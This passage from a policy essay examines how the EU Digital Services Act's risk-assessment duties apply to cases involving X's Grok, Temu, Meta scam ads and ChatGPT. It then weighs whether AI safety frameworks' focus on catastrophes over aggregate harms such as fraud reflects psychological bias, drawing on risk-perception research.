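The Act's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is about 10 per cent of the population, as the law professor Steve Peers (2026) explains in an overview of the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and supervises them. Their main duties are in three articles:

1. Under Article 34, a company must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, taking into account how severe and how probable they are. It must also do so before adding a feature that is likely to affect those risks critically.
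2. Under Article 35, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.
3. Under Article 37, it must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. If the auditor's opinion is anything less than positive, the company has a month to set out its response to the recommendations.

Article 34 lists four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights, including children's rights and consumer protection; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and harm involving gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being. Fraud and fake sexual images can each fall into more than one group.

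The Digital Services Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for an incident to count, although it does refer to "serious" consequences for well-being. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced AI models. The company has to assess the effect of its whole service, so 20,000 unconnected frauds on one platform belong in the same assessment.

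A case against TikTok shows how the Act's approach differs from a threshold for single incidents. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the "rabbit hole" effect of its main feed. A user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more of them, and repeated exposure can worsen anxiety or an eating disorder, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. Each video may do no measurable harm on its own, so a test that assessed videos separately could find nothing even if watching hundreds of them made a teenager ill.

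### How X rated child abuse images

A published risk assessment can give little information about the total harm. In one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that its controls were managing the risk. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X rated the spread of this material a "low risk item".

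Companies often reach such ratings by estimating the risk without safeguards and then lowering it to reflect how well the safeguards work. Suppose offenders try to post ten million abusive images in a year and a platform blocks 99.9 per cent of them. The 10,000 that get through are a thousandth of the attempts, so the company might rate the risk as low. If the number of attempts doubles, 20,000 images get through, but the platform still blocks 99.9 per cent and may give the same rating. Outsiders would need the number of images as well as the rating to see the change.

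Vergnolle also found that X's reports described protecting minors mostly in terms of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. These measures don't protect a girl who has no account but whose classmates post a fake picture of her.

None of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although X had built the chatbot into its service. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that X had to assess it either way. If companies can choose which products to include, even an accurate assessment of the rest may leave out the main source of harm. An auditor would catch such an omission only by checking what the company should have covered as well as what it did cover.

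### The Grok investigation

The Commission opened an investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026, about four weeks after the surge in sexualised images began. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), it is also examining whether X submitted a risk assessment before introducing Grok features that could critically affect those risks. At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation to cover X's new Grok-based system for recommending posts.

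The Act's closest equivalent to a capability threshold is the duty to assess a new feature before launch. The feature's likely effect on the service triggers this duty, regardless of what the underlying model can do. People could already make fake nude pictures with other tools, but X let them request the pictures in public, on a network with 115 million monthly users in the EU. A test of Grok's most advanced abilities would not have detected that change, but an assessment of the new feature could have. The Act does not, however, set a score that a feature must reach before a company may release it.

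The European Commission's list of enforcement actions showed no finding on Grok as of 6 November, and Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome on 3 December. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether new rules will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones.

The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the Act, in December 2025, for misleading blue check marks, poor information about advertisers and restrictions on researchers, but not for its risk assessments. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X.

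### Frequency in the Temu case

In May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. The decision, which concerned phone chargers and baby toys, is the clearest on frequency. Among other faults, Temu had seriously underestimated how often European customers would come across illegal products, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act*.

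Temu had relied on general information about online retail. The Commission instead had an independent organisation buy and test products from the site. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks. The Commission also used data from customs and product-safety authorities. It could therefore check Temu's account against evidence Temu hadn't produced.

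Frequency matters because a harm that is unlikely for each user can still affect many people on a large service. Temu has 75 million monthly users in the EU. If 1 per cent of them see an illegal product in a month, that is 750,000 people. A company that rated the risk as "unlikely" because each user's chance was 1 per cent would miss those 750,000 cases.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the 2024 assessment didn't reflect its current systems. In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to see whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

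The Commission later made a further preliminary finding that Temu had not increased its inspections or its number of human moderators in line with the growth in listings. It also found that Temu penalised individual stores rather than the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one store could keep selling through others, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). AI companies have the same problem when they close a gang's account and the gang opens another. Temu can still contest these findings.

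### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

In its main fraud case, the European Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Millions of these advertisements had appeared on screens in the EU billions of times, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

Some of the advertisements used AI-generated or altered images to make it seem that public figures had profited from an investment. People who clicked usually reached a fraudulent website that might ask for their payment details. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission* that, in the Commission's view, Meta had not properly assessed "the severity and probability of this risk".

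Impressions measure reach, and estimating expected harm from them also requires the share that lead to theft and the average loss. Suppose there were five billion impressions, one in 100,000 led to a theft, and the average loss was €1,000. That would mean 50,000 victims and €50 million in losses. At one theft per million impressions, the losses would be €5 million. Meta can count the impressions and clicks itself, but it would need reports from victims or banks to estimate the thefts.

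Meta identified the risk from scam ads in its first four annual assessments, but evidence suggests the risk remained largely unchanged, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The Commission also says Meta did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. If the finding stands, it is good evidence that a duty to assess harm achieves little unless someone also enforces the duty to reduce it.

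Poor reporting tools can also distort a count of harm, because a platform that makes reporting difficult will receive fewer reports and may look safer. In a separate part of the case, Meta agreed in November to let users reach its form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Users will also be able to choose "fraud" from a list. If Meta's fraud reports rise in 2027, the new form could be part of the reason.

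### How fast enforcement works

Decisions under the Act have taken about two years. The dates below come from the Commission's list and its announcement about Meta.

| Case | Opened | Latest result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, check marks, advertising and data access | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | Fine of €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
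| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | 31 months |
| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | Fine of €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | No finding listed by November 2026 | Unfinished |

The Commission has made 20 preliminary findings but has fined only these three companies, according to *Soziale Medien* on the German news site inSüdthüringen. Critics say the Commission is too hesitant. It replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that its aim is to improve services rather than to collect fines. That is reasonable for any one decision, but a fraud gang can change its methods many times in two years.

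The public also learns about the assessments late. The first companies made theirs in 2023 but did not publish them until November 2024, after the first audits. Each year, the Commission and a board of national regulators must publish an overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks across the designated services. The Act doesn't require them to add up the harm, so they can list fraud as a common problem without estimating what it costs Europeans.

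### What OpenAI must assess

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, its first designation of a chatbot. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. If publication follows the timetable of the first assessments, OpenAI's assessment will become public in about April 2028.

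The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. OpenAI clearly has to assess the search function. If criminals put a false bank telephone number on enough websites that ChatGPT's search gave it to one user in 100,000 each month, about 1,600 people a month would receive it. OpenAI must also take account of its advertising system, which it is extending across Europe, and publish an archive of the advertisements. The Meta case suggests that OpenAI should look for scams among them.

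It is less certain whether OpenAI must assess conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", the term also at issue with Grok. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

This question matters for high-volume misuse because a fraudster who asks ChatGPT to polish a message doesn't need its search function. Even if the Act covers the chat function, the fraudster sends the message by text or email, so ChatGPT isn't the service that spreads it. OpenAI could still have to consider the effect on consumer protection, since Article 34 also covers risks from the way people use a service. The Commission will probably have to settle this through its supervision of the company.

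In either case, researchers approved by regulators will gain the right to request data to study systemic risks and the company's measures against them. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A researcher could ask OpenAI how many accounts it closed for fraud, how long those accounts had been active and how many offenders came back. Other researchers will gain access only to public data, which will reveal little about private conversations.

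### What other AI developers could adopt

A model developer could publish a yearly estimate of the fraud and abuse on its service, using random samples of conversations as described earlier. Regulators probably couldn't order the developer to examine every conversation, because the Act keeps an EU-wide ban on general monitoring duties, according to the Commission's answers in Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*. Regulators could compare the estimate with other evidence, as they did with Temu. Testers posing as fraudsters could measure how often the model helped them, but they would still need the company's records to learn how many real fraudsters ask it for help.

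The Act requires a platform to deal with misuse even if the offenders could move elsewhere, so Meta has to address scam advertisements that could have run on another network. Under a similar rule, each of the five developers in the earlier example would have to account for the $20 million stolen with its model, even though the models are interchangeable, and their reports would add up to the full $100 million. That total would still include any thefts that would have happened without AI.

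Developers could also expand their safeguards as use grows, as the Commission expects Temu to do. If a company halves its price and the number of requests doubles, it would need to investigate about twice as many suspicious accounts to keep up. An auditor could also check 1,000 conversations that the company's filters had passed and count the frauds among them. However, the company would be paying that auditor, as platforms pay theirs now.

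Like the frameworks, the Act doesn't state how much total harm is acceptable, and people can disagree about which measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A developer that copied the Act's approach would know more about the fraud on its service but would still have to decide how much was acceptable.

### Where the approach fails

The Act works less well when people reach a model through other companies' applications. Grok was a relatively easy case because X had built it into a single very large service. If 100 dating apps with a million EU users each relied on the same model, they would have up to 100 million users together, but each would be far below the 45 million threshold, so none would have to carry out the yearly assessment. A romance scammer could use all 100 apps without any company having to add up the harm. The user threshold splits up the total harm, much as the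 single-incident rule does in California's law.

Aggregate harm from downloadable models is even harder to assess. Developers can estimate likely misuse before release but can't monitor it afterwards. A website that distributes a model may count downloads, but that count doesn't show how much misuse occurs, because one gang could send millions of messages with a single copy.

Much of the harm also happens where an AI developer can't see it. Researchers who wanted to trace a fraud from the AI request to the victim's loss would need records from the developer, the phone company and the bank, but the Act gives them no right to the bank's records.

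## Is the priority given to catastrophes a bias?

The Digital Services Act makes platforms assess harms of every size, while most frontier safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. Psychologists have found that people fear some disasters far more than the average toll justifies, so fear could explain the narrow scope. This is plausible, but most of the research behind it concerns the general public, not the people who write safety rules. There are also reasons to put catastrophes first that don't depend on fear.

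### Dread, probability and number

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the classic account of how people judge hazards. Slovic used people's ratings of 81 hazards on many qualities to place each hazard on two axes, "dread" and "unknown". Hazards scored high on dread if people saw them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, and high on unknown if they seemed new, invisible or poorly understood. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. An engineered pathogen would probably score high on both axes and a scam text low on both.

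College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The specialists' rankings followed the number of deaths in an average year much more closely than the other two groups' rankings did.

Slovic didn't treat the public's view as a simple mistake. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it suggested that engineers understood reactors less well than they had thought. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can warn of larger ones, whereas people learn little from one more car crash.

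Dread can also lead to deaths. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimates how many Americans died on the road because they avoided flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each of the next 12 months with the average for the same month in 1996–2000, and deducted nine a month because 2001 had already been slightly worse than average. That left 1,505 extra fatal crashes and about 1,595 deaths, six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people are most likely to drive instead of fly, rose by 5.2 per cent in the three months after the attacks, compared with 1 per cent earlier in the year. Traffic and crashes returned to normal after a year.

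Gigerenzer warned that his number was an estimate, because such a study can't rule out every other cause. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to his first, shorter study, questioned whether national totals can support a claim about individuals. The totals don't show that the people who died had given up a flight. Airport security also became slower after the attacks, so some travellers may have driven to save time.

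The size of the effect also depends on the method. *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, by Sivak and Flannagan, reports that Gigerenzer's first study found 353 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, and re-examines that figure with a different baseline. *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends and found 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all. The attacks probably led to many extra road deaths, but the number is uncertain and fear may not explain all of them.

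Dread does not always have this result. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport or long experience of terrorism may explain the difference.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes a related tendency. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee that he discusses, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock, painful but not dangerous:

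| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid the penalty | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The bad outcome is 99 times as likely in the second row. People offered 18 times as much to avoid the penalty but less than 1.5 times as much to avoid the shock. The payments were hypothetical, but they suggest that someone frightened of a pandemic might want much the same precautions whether its chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

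People can also treat a very small risk as zero. In another study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90 per cent said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, that risk adds up to 1 per cent. Someone who considers frauds one at a time could dismiss a large total in the same way.

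Concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims either. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of Americans what they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average offers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This insensitivity could lead people to treat a million frauds much like 10,000, but it could also lead them to treat a pandemic that kills five million people much like one that kills 50,000, so it doesn't particularly favour catastrophes.

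### Do the people who write the rules follow the same pattern?

People who write frameworks and safety laws may share these reactions, and so write strict rules for dreadful harms while leaving out familiar ones that do as much damage. Legislators could also respond to public fear without feeling it themselves. Kuran and Sunstein describe one version of this, the availability cascade, in which a danger seems more likely the more people talk about it, until officials come under pressure to act.

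The thresholds alone can't show that fear led companies to prioritize catastrophes. Someone terrified of extinction might write the same document as someone who calmly judged it to be worse because nobody could recover from it, or as a company that wanted a narrow framework because it was cheaper to follow. OpenAI gives a reason unrelated to fear when it requires a harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", but that may not be its real reason.

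Better evidence would come from the people who make the decisions:

1. Researchers could show framework authors and legislators pairs of risks with the same expected harm and the same chance of recovery, only one of which is dreadful. If the participants consistently demanded stricter rules for the dreadful one, dread would be the likely cause.
2. They could change the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of 100 and see whether the participants changed their priorities.
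3. Drafts and minutes could show whether the authors considered fraud, what reasons they gave for excluding it, and whether they gave those reasons before or after deciding.
4. A history of revisions could show whether thresholds changed after frightening news or after new test results.

Researchers could add the first two experiments to surveys of officials such as *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which covered 2022 and 2023.

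The evidence is indirect and mixed. Slovic's specialists were less influenced by dread than the public, although they were neither AI developers nor legislators. Sunstein warns that regulatory agencies can neglect probability, as individuals do. Most frameworks give no probabilities, which could reflect this neglect or simply an inability to estimate them. Sunstein accepts that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when people can't assign probabilities.

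### Reasons that do not depend on fear

The simplest reason to give catastrophes priority is that some losses are permanent. Human extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it would also prevent all future lives. But most thresholds are far below extinction. California's law starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The low end of OpenAI's definition is $200 billion, roughly what Hurricane Katrina cost in today's money, and the American economy recovered from Katrina.

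Small incidents can also cause permanent losses, such as suicides after sextortion. Permanence therefore supports a special rule for extinction or the lasting collapse of society much more than it supports a rule that covers a repairable attack on a power grid but excludes those suicides.

A second reason is that society can learn from frequent harms, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that this inability to learn, rather than uncertainty, is the best case for acting in advance against rare catastrophes. The argument is strong for extinction but weaker for smaller disasters, because people can learn a great deal from them. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA redesigned the boosters and flew again.

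The argument also assumes that society uses its chances to learn. Suppose a type of fraud costs its victims $1 billion in its first year. If banks and police halve the losses every year, the total will never exceed $2 billion. If losses fall by only 5 per cent a year, the total will approach $20 billion, and if they don't fall at all, it will grow without limit. The chance to learn justifies giving fraud less priority only if losses fall.

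Harm that builds up through many separate incidents can continue for years without anyone treating it as an emergency. Losses reported to the FBI rose every year from 2020 to 2025, and four annual risk assessments apparently did little to reduce scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. In a much deadlier example from Gigerenzer, preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people would avoid hospitals even after learning this.

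A third reason to give catastrophes priority is that their probability is uncertain. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. The paper uses the space shuttle Challenger as an example. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Someone who thought each figure equally likely to be right should estimate the risk at about 1 in 200, because the engineers' figure accounts for nearly all of the average.

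Critics can reply that this principle would let anyone block a technology by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who carries no weapon but promises a vast reward in exchange for a wallet. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and says decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He adds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. El Louadi (2025), however, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges two predictions that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

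Uncertainty increases the weight of everyday harms too. If AI is equally likely to have caused 1 per cent or 10 per cent of the cyber-enabled fraud reported to the FBI in 2025, its expected share is 5.5 per cent, or about $970 million. But those estimates differ by a factor of ten, while the shuttle estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Wider uncertainty and a possibly heavy tail both favour precautions against catastrophes. They don't justify ignoring fraud, and Price himself wants the same community to deal with short-term and long-term risks.

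The last reason for giving catastrophes priority is that a safeguard applied before release, such as a capability threshold, helps most when the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. If the developer can find and close a gang's account within a day, such a safeguard would prevent only a day of fraud. But if someone uses a model to make and release a pathogen, closing their account won't help the people already infected.

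But if the purpose of a gate is to prevent mistakes that nobody can correct, developers also have a reason to use one for some releases that would never cause a catastrophe. A developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, even if each person who misuses it does little damage. Harm can also happen quickly. Grok produced a large number of sexualised images soon after the release of a photo-editing feature, so a gate before that release could have prevented a great deal of harm.

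### Disasters that have never happened

People may also worry too little about catastrophes. Wiener argues that people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophic risks, a problem he calls the "tragedy of the uncommons" and attributes partly to an "unavailability heuristic". People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, so they may assume a disaster won't happen if it never has.

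Insurance purchases show that concern about disasters fades quickly, even when one has happened before. Sunstein cites research showing that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently. The share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then steadily falls.

Wiener gives two further causes. One is mass numbing, in which very large numbers of deaths fail to produce a correspondingly large response. The other is underdeterrence, meaning that the threat of punishment is too weak to make people careful. For example, if a company worth $1 trillion caused a pandemic that cost $50 trillion, the victims could recover at most 2 per cent of their losses from the company, and if the pandemic killed everyone, there would be no court to hear the case.

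The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers. Wiener argues that the reverse is true of rare catastrophes, because experts can study a danger that nobody has experienced. If so, a framework that gives priority to catastrophes may correct a common bias rather than express one. However, people who already worry about catastrophes may be more likely to take jobs writing these frameworks, so their greater concern isn't independent proof that the danger is large.

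A study of AI campaigns supports Wiener's view of the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, while concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. The study tested messages, but several of its authors work for organisations that try to influence opinion. People can also be unmoved by a message without being wrong about the risk.

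People can neglect a danger before it happens and dread it afterward. Few Americans worried about an attack like September 11 beforehand, but many avoided flying after it. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale, so the public may underestimate the risk of one now and overreact after the first, perhaps by demanding strict rules against a repeat while still neglecting other dangers.

### Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

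Concern about catastrophes, even when well founded, could do damage if it left less attention for everything else. Critics of existential-risk warnings often argue that it does, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today". He replies that we can care about both, though he accepts that time and money are limited.

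*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the hypothesis with 10,800 people. The first (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, the second (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third (June) had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how large their impact would be.

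The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risks. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, were less consistent:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
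|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because making many comparisons increases the chance of mistaking a random difference for a real effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the only significant change was an increase in concern.

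The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment narrowly missed that standard, so it deserves some attention. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, whose unadjusted result implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. A small distraction effect remains possible, so the finding of no "consistent evidence" of distraction in the results is safer than the paper's title, which says that existential-risk narratives do not distract.

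One commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, accepts the finding but objects to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom". It argues that one worry about AI usually goes along with others instead of replacing them. The increase in the first experiment fits that view, but the third experiment gives it little support.

Participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. This counts against the idea that legislators concentrate on catastrophes simply because the public dreads them most. A legislator who followed these participants' views would probably start with bias, misinformation and jobs. The finding doesn't show whether legislators or framework authors have fears of their own.

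The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, but the dispute over frameworks is also about money and staff. An engineer who spends a month building a filter for questions about pathogens can't spend that month on fraud prevention, even if she worries equally about both. Researchers could test for this diversion of resources by comparing the staff time and computing power companies devoted to preventing fraud and image abuse before and after they adopted frameworks. They would also need to count shared benefits, since tools built to find someone making a weapon may help a company find a fraud gang.
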